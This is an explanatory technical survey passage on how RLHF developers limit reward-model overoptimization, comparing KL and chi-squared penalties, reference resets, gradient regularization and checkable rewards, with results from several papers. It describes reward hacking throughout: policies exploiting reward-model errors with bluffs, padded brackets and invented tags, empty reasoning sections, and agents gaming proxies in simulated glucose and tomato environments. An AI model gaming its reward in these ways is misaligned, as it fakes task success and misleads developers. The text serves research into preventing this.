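Unlike a frozen reward model, this surrogate has the right slope at the old policy, and its error shrinks faster than the predicted gain as updates get smaller. But *J* is the average of the reward used in training. With a learned reward model, that is the proxy reward, so the guarantee of steady improvement can hold while true reward falls.

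The more common version of PPO uses clipping instead of a KL limit. With a clipping range of 0.2, the objective stops favoring further increases in a token's probability once it has risen by 20% relative to the policy that generated the batch. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that clipping does not define a formal trust region. *Or Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) adds that clipping limits neither the KL divergence of an update nor the total drift over many updates. For example, if clipping works as intended, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% in one batch, but it can pass 50% after 22 such batches.

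| | Centre | Error it addresses | What changes its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-update limit | Policy that generated the batch | Stale samples | Usually nothing, sometimes measured KL |
| KL penalty in RLHF | Reference policy | Reward-model error | The developer or a KL target |
| Adaptive trust region | Current accepted design | Surrogate error | Actual improvement divided by predicted improvement |

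Even as protection against reward-model error, the KL penalty may be poorly targeted, because it measures distance from the reference policy rather than from the reward model's training data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the error in a policy's average reward by the reward model's error on its training data, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that data. The training comparisons may come from a mixture of older policies, in which case staying near the reference policy does not guarantee staying near the data.

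Training code also estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses. Tang and colleagues describe a common practice of clipping each response's log probability ratio to reduce noise. Clipping introduces an error that more samples do not correct. With a threshold of 5, for example, a response that has become 150 times as probable receives about the same penalty each time it is sampled as one that has become a million times as probable.

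### Penalties compared with early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but not a measurably higher gold reward. The penalty therefore widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so they left it out of their other reinforcement learning experiments. They cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

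A simplified case shows why a penalty might do no more than stop training early. Suppose each update maximizes proxy reward minus a coefficient *b* times the KL divergence from the previous policy. Each update then multiplies the current probabilities by exp(*r̂*/*b*) and renormalizes, so after *k* updates the policy is

$$\pi_k(y) \ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\hat r(y)/b}$$

A KL penalty to the original reference policy with coefficient *b*/*k* has exactly the same solution. Training without a reference penalty therefore follows the same path of tilted policies, and adding the penalty only determines where training ends. Gao and colleagues' penalized runs reached higher proxy reward, so real training does not follow this path exactly.

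A KL penalty can still be useful for stopping policy change, because a penalized run settles at a particular divergence and training a few hundred steps too long does little harm. But choosing the penalty coefficient β requires measurements of true reward or a guess. Early stopping takes fewer runs to tune, because one unpenalized run produces checkpoints at many divergences, while each value of β needs its own run.

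To find out whether the penalty does more than stop training, researchers would need to compare runs with and without it at equal KL, across a range of learning rates, batch sizes and reward models. If the penalized runs consistently had higher true reward, that would show that the penalty also leads training to better policies. The comparison should include qualities that the gold model may not score, such as the variety of responses, because the penalty might preserve them. Continuing the penalized runs long after they settle would also help. If true reward fell while KL stayed constant, the penalty would not be reliable even as a way to stop training.

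Gao and colleagues noticed one sign that the path a policy takes from its starting point affects overoptimization. PPO limits how much the policy changes in each update, which slows the growth of KL from the initial policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, though the researchers did not know why.

Limiting divergence also excludes good policies. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that limits on distance can suppress valuable improvement and leave the objective uncorrected. In the example with bluffs, the best budget for the faulty reward model is 0.41 nats, but a policy that always gives good answers is ln(1/0.29), or 1.24 nats, from the reference policy. Wang and colleagues' algorithm changes the reward instead of adding an explicit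 KL penalty, and uses KL only to judge how large the correction should be.

### Moving the reference policy

A trust-region method recentres its region after each successful step. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with direct alignment algorithms. In Trust Region DPO, its version for DPO, a hard update copies the policy's parameters into the reference policy after a fixed number of steps. A soft update moves the reference parameters a fixed fraction of the way toward the policy's after every step.

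DPO's loss surface flattens as training fits the comparisons. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this makes an early fall in the probability of dataset responses hard to reverse, while unseen responses become more probable. Updating the reference policy moves the implied reward β ln(π/π_ref) back toward zero, which restores the curvature. They say only that the process "resembles" trust-region optimization.

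GPT-4 compared 500 outputs from each method with DPO's. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on dialogue, soft updates won 42.4% of comparisons and lost 32.4%. On Reddit summaries, hard updates every 512 steps won 47.4% and lost 42.0%. That lead passed the paper's significance test, but the gap between wins and losses is only about 1.3 standard errors. Larger models gave mixed results. With 6.9 billion parameters, hard updates won 49.4% of summary comparisons and lost 41.0%, while soft updates won 40.0% and lost 47.8%.

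Updating the reference model too quickly did serious harm on the summarization task. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with soft updates that moved the reference 80% of the way to the current policy at each step won only 19.0% of comparisons and lost 75.4%. But the same setting raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, from 18.2% to 27.3%. Developers therefore have to tune the schedule for each task.

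In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with an explicit reward model. They trained policies with a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which computes advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt. In most experiments, they reset the reference to the current policy every 200 steps. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled the training comparisons and judged the policies' summaries against those in the dataset.

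| Policy | DPO | Trust Region DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points in three of the four cases, while Trust Region DPO made little difference in any of them. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that resets help by keeping the policy away from narrow peaks in the reward model, and DPO has no separate reward model.

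As with repeated updates, if training converges between resets, *k* rounds with coefficient β should end at the same policy as one round with β/*k*. Ackermann and colleagues compared resetting the reference at β = 0.3 with keeping it fixed at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps, proxy reward was similar, but the run with resets had much higher gold reward. KL alone did not determine gold reward in this setting, since no fixed coefficient matched the resets when they plotted gold reward against KL from the initial policy. Lowering β in stages with a fixed reference helped, but less than resetting did.

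These methods move the centre on a schedule, without first checking that true reward has improved. To see the risk, suppose we apply resets to the example with bluffs, where β is 1 and training converges before each reset.

| Round | KL from latest reference | KL from original policy | True reward | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
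| 3 | 0.18 | 1.59 | 0.17 | −0.84 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 2.68 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

In each round, the policy moves about the same distance from that round's reference, so the KL penalty does not indicate that true reward has begun to fall. A ratio test would shorten the step after round 2 and reject the policy from round 3.

A developer could add the missing check by asking people to compare the new policy with the current reference before each reset. If the new policy lost, the developer would return to the reference and train again with a larger β. A run of 1,500 steps with a reset every 200 has seven resets, so the checks would take 16,800 labels at 2,400 comparisons each. That is enough to detect a large fall in true reward but not to measure the ratio precisely. Neither Gorbatovski and colleagues nor Ackermann and colleagues tested such a loop on language models.

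### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient of proxy reward jumped after each reset and then shrank once the reward levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses, and small random changes to the policy's parameters lowered its reward less. They took this as evidence that training had reached a flatter part of the reward surface.

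The argument is that true quality usually changes little between similar responses, so if adding a few brackets greatly raises a wrong answer's score, the jump is probably an error in the reward. The accompanying proof establishes a version of this claim for policies that choose points in a continuous space with normally distributed noise. Language models choose discrete tokens, so the proof does not directly cover them.

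Gradient regularization seeks flat regions explicitly by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]\big\|^2$$

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. To estimate the effect of the second term, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. In one experiment this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

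On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano both to label the training comparisons and to judge the results.

| Qwen 2.5 policy | Before RL | No limit | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

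Removing the KL penalty without replacing it made every policy worse, even though each run stopped at its best measured win rate during training. The advantage of gradient regularization is less certain. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Win rates averaged 32.6% with gradient regularization, 30.6% with resets and 30.4% with a KL penalty, but win rates with the KL penalty ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across repeats. Resets did best in the repeat with the most accurate reward model.

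Gradient regularization has no centre, radius or acceptance test. It also offers no protection where the reward model is wrong over a broad region. For example, a reward model that consistently scores longer answers higher need not have a sharp peak. Ackermann and colleagues did not observe flat but incorrect peaks, though they warn that their method could favour them.

### Checkable rewards

Developers often drop the KL penalty when training models to solve math or programming problems. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, removes it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also sets the coefficient to zero, following recent practice. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3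 dropped the penalty, while the Kimi K2 team kept it for stability.

DAPO raised accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30% with basic GRPO to 50%, but the reported intermediate results do not isolate the effect of removing the KL penalty. DAPO keeps PPO's per-update clipping but widens the upper range to 0.28 so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. The clipping still limits errors from stale samples, although DAPO no longer limits the policy's total drift.

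Theory supports dropping the penalty when the checker is exact, because proxy and true reward are then the same. The ratio of actual to predicted improvement is always 1, and a stronger tilt never lowers true reward. The necessary divergence can also be small. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a policy that always solves it needs a KL divergence of only ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, from the reference. In practice, training also changes length and style, and divergence adds up over tokens. A shift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 200 nats over a response of 20,000 tokens, which is near the maximum length that DAPO allows. A KL budget chosen for short chat responses would make little sense for responses this long.

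The penalty can still stabilize training. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training on questions about video easily collapsed without it, and that a coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented this. At that strength, 100 nats of divergence lowers the reward by only 0.01 points, so the penalty hardly limited how far the policy could exploit the reward. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) keeps the penalty to reduce drift when training data are limited, using either a fixed reference or a moving average of past policies. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) also includes a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference in its mathematical analysis of right-or-wrong rewards.

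The penalty may also protect qualities that the checker doesn't measure. Without it, every policy that always reaches the right answer earns the same reward, even if its reasoning is unreadable. With it, the exponential tilt keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among correct responses, so the ratio of readable to unreadable correct solutions stays the same as before training.

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) notes that checkers also make mistakes: a program may extract an answer incorrectly or fail to match it with the reference answer. DAPO's developers reduced such errors by rewriting problems so that every answer was an integer. Models can also exploit format rules. In the visual-spatial experiments, some responses satisfied the format rule with an empty reasoning section. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses earned it by repeating empty sections.

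In tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Ackermann and colleagues showed how much the choice depends on the checker. They trained the same policies using either a rule-based checker or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to judge correctness, then measured accuracy on held-out problems.

| Reward | Policy | No limit | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
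| Rules | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With rules, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points. The penalty must have interfered with how the network learned, perhaps by slowing it down, because the ideal solution to the penalized problem does not explain the loss. At the coefficient used, 0.05, a fully flexible policy that started with one success in 1,000 would end up correct more than 99.99% of the time. A smaller coefficient might have done less harm, since the coefficient was not tuned for this task.

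With the language-model judge, the larger policy's accuracy fell to 1.9% when training had no limit. Although the judge was given the correct answer, it still gave high scores to responses full of brackets and invented tags in similar runs with the smaller policy.

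## Heavy-tailed reward errors and chi-squared penalties

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. Whether it also limits the harm, which is the developer's aim, depends on how large the reward model's errors can get. If a quantity always lies within a range of width *B*, a policy at a KL divergence of *K* nats cannot change its average by more than *B*√(*K*/2). With a budget of 0.02 nats, for example, average true reward can change by at most 10% of its range. Proxy reward usually has no fixed range, though, so how much its average can change depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare.

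### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL

The tail of a distribution is the probability of exceeding a high value *t*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−*at*) with *a* above zero, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and the probability of a value more than 10 standard deviations above its mean is below 10⁻²³. A tail of 1/*t*² is heavy, and gives a probability of 1 in 100 for a value above 10 and 1 in a million for a value above 1,000.

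Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true reward is light-tailed, the small divergence keeps its average close to the reference policy's, so even a very large gain in proxy reward can come with almost no gain in true reward.

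The construction is simple. Choose a threshold *t* and raise the total probability of responses that score above it from *p* to *q*. Scale down the probability of everything else, and keep the relative probabilities within each group as they were. The divergence is then

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Let *p* = 1/*t*² and *q* = 10/*t*. The change moves nearly 10/*t* of probability to scores above *t*, which adds at least about 10 to the mean.

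| Threshold *t* | Old probability | New probability | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

At *t* = 10,000, only 1 response in 1,000 comes from the extreme group, so average true reward can change by at most 0.1% of its range. Replacing 10 with 1,000 would work just as well at a higher threshold. The construction fails with a light tail. If the tail is e^(−*t*), the KL divergence is about 10 nats however large *t* is, and if rewards are normal, it grows in proportion to *t*.

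The exponential tilt is also undefined for a heavy-tailed reward. Its normalizing constant *Z*, the reference policy's average of e^(*r̂*/β), is infinite at every penalty strength β, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

Training may not find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing, and they expect little true improvement even if the developer caps the KL. Their argument uses a toy model in which a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the exploited errors are. Once those errors supply most of the proxy reward, exploiting them half as often loses about half the reward, while lowering the quality of ordinary responses loses almost none. Under a KL cap, optimization would therefore sacrifice ordinary quality. They did not test this on a trained policy.

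### Light tails and independent errors

The same paper also includes a positive result, in which the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the best policy under a KL penalty reaches arbitrarily high true reward as β shrinks.

When the error is independent of true reward, the tilt shifts the distribution of true reward exactly as it would with a perfect reward model, even though it also gives extra weight to high errors. The errors only increase the divergence needed for a given gain in true reward. If true reward is normal with variance 1 and the error is normal with variance 4, raising average true reward by 1 requires a divergence of 2.5 nats, compared with 0.5 nats for a perfect reward model.

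It is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues describe a normal true reward with variance 1, and an error that is normal with variance 4 when true reward lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. As the selection threshold rises, nearly all the responses that pass it come from the middle group, because only they can have large errors. Average true reward then approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the middle group the responses nearest 1 pass most easily.)

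To find out which case applies in practice, they scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They also had Llama 7B-chat generate 16,000 short sequences for Starling to score. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier.

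Sampling gives little information about events rarer than one in the sample size, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama, with an average reward only about 0.03 higher. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a few extreme scores could still exist.

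Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization, even though these results suggest that reward models are light-tailed and that light-tailed, independent errors prevent it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because whatever earns a response an undeserved high score may also make it worse. This happens with the bluffs in the earlier example. Their scores never exceed 2, so there is no heavy tail, but true reward still falls.

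### Bounding the reward

A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by capping each response's score, but not by passing the average score through a bounded function. An extreme policy can bring that function close to its ceiling, and after that only reducing KL can raise the objective further. Kwa and colleagues note that every near-optimal policy then has about the same true reward as the reference policy.

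How much a cap helps with ordinary errors depends on where it is set. In the example with bluffs, a cap of 1 gives bluffs and good answers equal scores, so even the strongest tilt keeps the original ratio of 1 bluff to 29 good answers, and true reward reaches 0.93. With a cap of 1.5, bluffs still score highest, and a strong enough tilt produces only bluffs. To know to choose 1, a developer would already have to know that the scores above it were wrong.

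A cap also hides real differences between outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

### Charging for the probability ratio

Chi-squared divergence replaces the logarithm in KL with the probability ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)$$

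A response that the policy has made 1,000 times as probable counts as 6.9 in the average that defines KL and as 999 in the average that defines chi-squared. The policies in the table above, whose KL shrinks toward zero, all have a chi-squared divergence of about 100. With a slightly lighter tail of 1/*t*³, the chi-squared divergence would be about 100*t*, so the penalty would grow as the policy moved further into the tail.

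The useful property of chi-squared follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any quantity *f* whose standard deviation under the reference policy is σ_*f*,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[f]\big| \ \le\ \sigma_f\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

If *f* is the reward model's error, a chi-squared limit therefore bounds how much the average error can grow, provided the error has a finite variance. (A tail of 1/*t*² is just heavy enough to make the variance infinite.)

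Under a chi-squared limit, the best policy weights responses linearly by score instead of exponentially. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this policy multiplies each reference probability by the amount by which the score exceeds some threshold, and drops responses below the threshold. In the example with bluffs, a threshold of 0 removes the plain answers and leaves 94% good answers and 6% bluffs. True reward is then 0.87, whereas no exponential tilt gets above 0.50, because a tilt strong enough to remove the plain answers multiplies the good answers by a large factor and the bluffs by that factor twice. Linear weighting only postpones the problem, since a threshold close to 2 leaves only bluffs.

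### A lower bound on true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from the inequality. They call a learned or hand-written reward a proxy if it correlates positively with true reward under the reference policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, a policy whose true reward has fallen from its peak but still exceeds the reference policy's is overoptimized but not reward hacking.

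Let *c* be the correlation, and let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of true reward *r* and proxy reward *r̂*, all under the reference policy. For any policy π that never gives a response the reference policy could not give,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]}{\sigma} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\hat r]}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)$$

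The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy minus *c* times the true reward then has mean 0 and variance 1 − *c*² under that policy, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound limits its average under π. Rearranging this bound gives the result.

If the correlation is 0.8, the proxy gain is one standard deviation and the chi-squared divergence is 1, true reward is guaranteed to rise by at least (1 − √0.36)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. The correlation in the example with bluffs is also 0.80, so we can compare this bound with the actual effect of the exponential tilt.

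| Tilt strength | Proxy gain (in σ̂) | Chi-squared | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 3.04 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 14.65 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

The bound correctly guarantees an improvement at strengths 1 and 2, but it doesn't show where true reward peaks. The guarantee is higher at 2 than at 1, although true reward began falling at 1.57.

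Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound. If *g* is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain in standard deviations is at least

$$c\,g - \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

Chi-squared is never smaller than *g*², so the square root always exists. For the case just worked out, the tighter bound is 0.8 instead of 0.5. In the example with bluffs, the tighter bound equals the actual gain, because with only three possible responses true reward can depart from the proxy in only one way, and the bluffs make that departure unfavourable.

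Both bounds require the correlation, which also sets the strength of the penalty. At a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared of 2, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees a gain of 0.19 if the correlation is 0.8 and no gain if it is 0.7. Estimating the correlation requires measuring true reward on the reference policy's responses, and rare errors make the estimate unreliable. In the example with bluffs, if the sample contained no bluffs, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1 and the formula would give a penalty of zero. Liu, Sun and Zheng write that nobody has a principled method for choosing the value.

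The bound also doesn't guarantee an improvement. Keeping the reference policy makes the right-hand side zero, so a developer who maximizes it can avoid a negative guarantee but may not be able to get a positive one. For single responses and a fully flexible policy, a small enough policy change improves true reward because the covariance between the two rewards starts out positive. A real network may be unable to make that change. In tasks with many steps, the environment also restricts which situations a policy can bring about, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that a general guarantee of improvement is hard to obtain.

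### Agents that act over many steps

For such tasks, the bound uses occupancy measures instead of response probabilities. Karwowski and colleagues' vector η lists how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Rescaling η so that its entries add up to 1 gives the policy's occupancy measure.

Comparing only the actions that two policies take in a given situation can miss most of the difference between them. Suppose the reference policy makes an irreversible mistake with probability 0.01% per step, and a new policy makes it with probability 1%. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.04 nats per step. But over 100 steps, the chance of the mistake rises from 1% to 63%, and the agent spends much of its time in situations the reference policy rarely reached. Laidlaw and colleagues observed a more gradual version of this in a simulation of diabetes care. The proxy reward penalized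 insulin use, so the policy gave slightly less each time, and glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

A policy already computes its action probabilities, so they are easier to compare than occupancy measures. To compare occupancy measures, Laidlaw and colleagues train a separate discriminator network to tell which of the two policies produced a given situation and action. Its output estimates the logarithm of the probability ratio. They use this estimate to compute a penalty, which they subtract from the reward. For a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, penalties based on occupancy measures and action probabilities are the same.

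The comparison of the penalties covered five environments, including a simulated pandemic in which the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and a small grid where a robot could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler instead of watering tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
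|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Using some penalty mattered far more than which one was used. In the glucose environment, the switch to occupancy measures made nearly all the difference, and chi-squared added little. In the RLHF experiment, where a larger reward model was used in place of true reward, the margin of 0.13 was small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.27 with KL and 0.07 with chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best coefficient for each penalty by its true reward, which a developer could do only by measuring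 true reward. However, chi-squared tended to work across a wider range of coefficients.

Liu, Sun and Zheng used the same five environments to test a method that trains the policy against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation. Its worst-case returns were higher than those of Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and its true rewards were competitive. The new method had an advantage on worst-case return because it optimizes that measure. They also found that, with the original short training schedule, the discriminator underestimated how unusual some behaviour was, and policies still reached situations the reference policy never did. Training the discriminator for longer reduced this substantially in some of the environments.

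### Chi-squared preference optimization

Direct alignment algorithms can use the same penalty. DPO treats β ln(π/π_ref) as its implied reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add the ratio itself:

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

The rest of DPO is unchanged except for a clip on extreme values. The new formula corresponds to a penalty that combines chi-squared and KL. Chi-squared alone can push a probability to exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover the reward from the policy. The KL term prevents this. If rewards span a range *R*, the combined penalty lets a response become at most roughly 1 + *R*/β times as probable, compared with e^(*R*/β) for KL alone. For *R*/β = 10, those factors are about 11 and 22,000.

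Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of comparisons, and a worthless response makes up the rest. With *n* = 1,000, there is a 14% chance that no comparison includes either rare response. The reward model may then confuse the two. If it does, at β = 0.072 the KL-penalized policy gives the bad rare response 50% of the time, and its true reward is no better than the reference policy's 0.25. With the combined penalty at the same β, the policy gives the bad response 0.4% of the time and its true reward is 0.49. A larger β would prevent the KL-penalized policy's failure here, but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case where no β works well.

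Their theorem compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π\*. With β tuned for that comparison, true reward falls short of π\*'s by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *V* limits the differences between implied rewards, |Π| is the number of policies the algorithm can choose from, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. What matters is that only π\* needs to be close to the reference policy. Other policies may lie far from the data without weakening the guarantee. (Huang and colleagues define chi-squared with an extra factor of ½, which the formula here leaves out.)

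The theorem assumes that the reference policy generated the compared responses, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the network can represent the ideal policy. It therefore covers errors from too little data but not from systematically wrong labels. The factor e^(2*R*) is already about 22,000 for a reward range of 5, so the formula is useless for calculating how many labels to buy.

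Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | Chi-squared version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The methods are indistinguishable at DPO's usual setting (top row). With a small β or too much training, the chi-squared version still degrades, but much less than DPO, partly because its penalty is stronger at the same β. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to corrupted labels and to labels that need privacy protection.

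### Tests with heavy-tailed rewards

Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps proxy gain finite for many heavy-tailed rewards. Rényi divergence is a family of measures in which order 1 is KL divergence and order 2 is ln(1 + χ²). The result limits how far the reward model's score can inflate, but does not by itself show that true reward improves.

Scores from open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so Zhang and colleagues made the tails heavier by raising the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the altered scores and evaluated it with a stronger reward model on 128 held-out prompts. The stronger model's score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off with penalties of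 order 2 to 10.

In a second test, the heavy tails came from the reward model's own weaknesses. The policy's output went to an 8-billion-parameter reward model as raw token numbers, without the prompt, so the policy could search for meaningless sequences that happened to score well. The score from a separate reward model again rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but it levelled off under the penalties of orders 2 and 4.

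Zhang and colleagues used the same coefficient, 1, for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher-order penalties were also stronger. A KL penalty with a larger coefficient might have prevented some of the collapse, but the experiments don't include one.

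## Conservative reward estimates

A conservative estimate lowers the proxy reward where the data give it little support, and the policy maximizes this lowered reward. A KL or chi-squared penalty instead leaves the proxy reward unchanged and penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

Much of the work on conservative estimates comes from offline model-based optimization, the problem of choosing a design using only a fixed dataset of past designs and their measured values. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) gives proteins and aircraft as examples, because testing a new one can be expensive or dangerous. A trust-region method won't work here because it needs a true measurement after every step. Training a policy against a frozen reward model is the same kind of problem, because developers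 collect all the human judgements before training starts.

### Why a maximizer finds overestimates

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, as in the earlier example of 20 equally good checkpoints, and the excess grows with the number of candidates. If a surrogate scores 100 equally good designs with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 1, the highest score is about 2.5 too high on average. With 10,000 designs, the average excess is about 3.9. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that the best-scoring of *K* candidates is overrated by at most σ√(2 ln *K*) on average if the errors have standard deviation σ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

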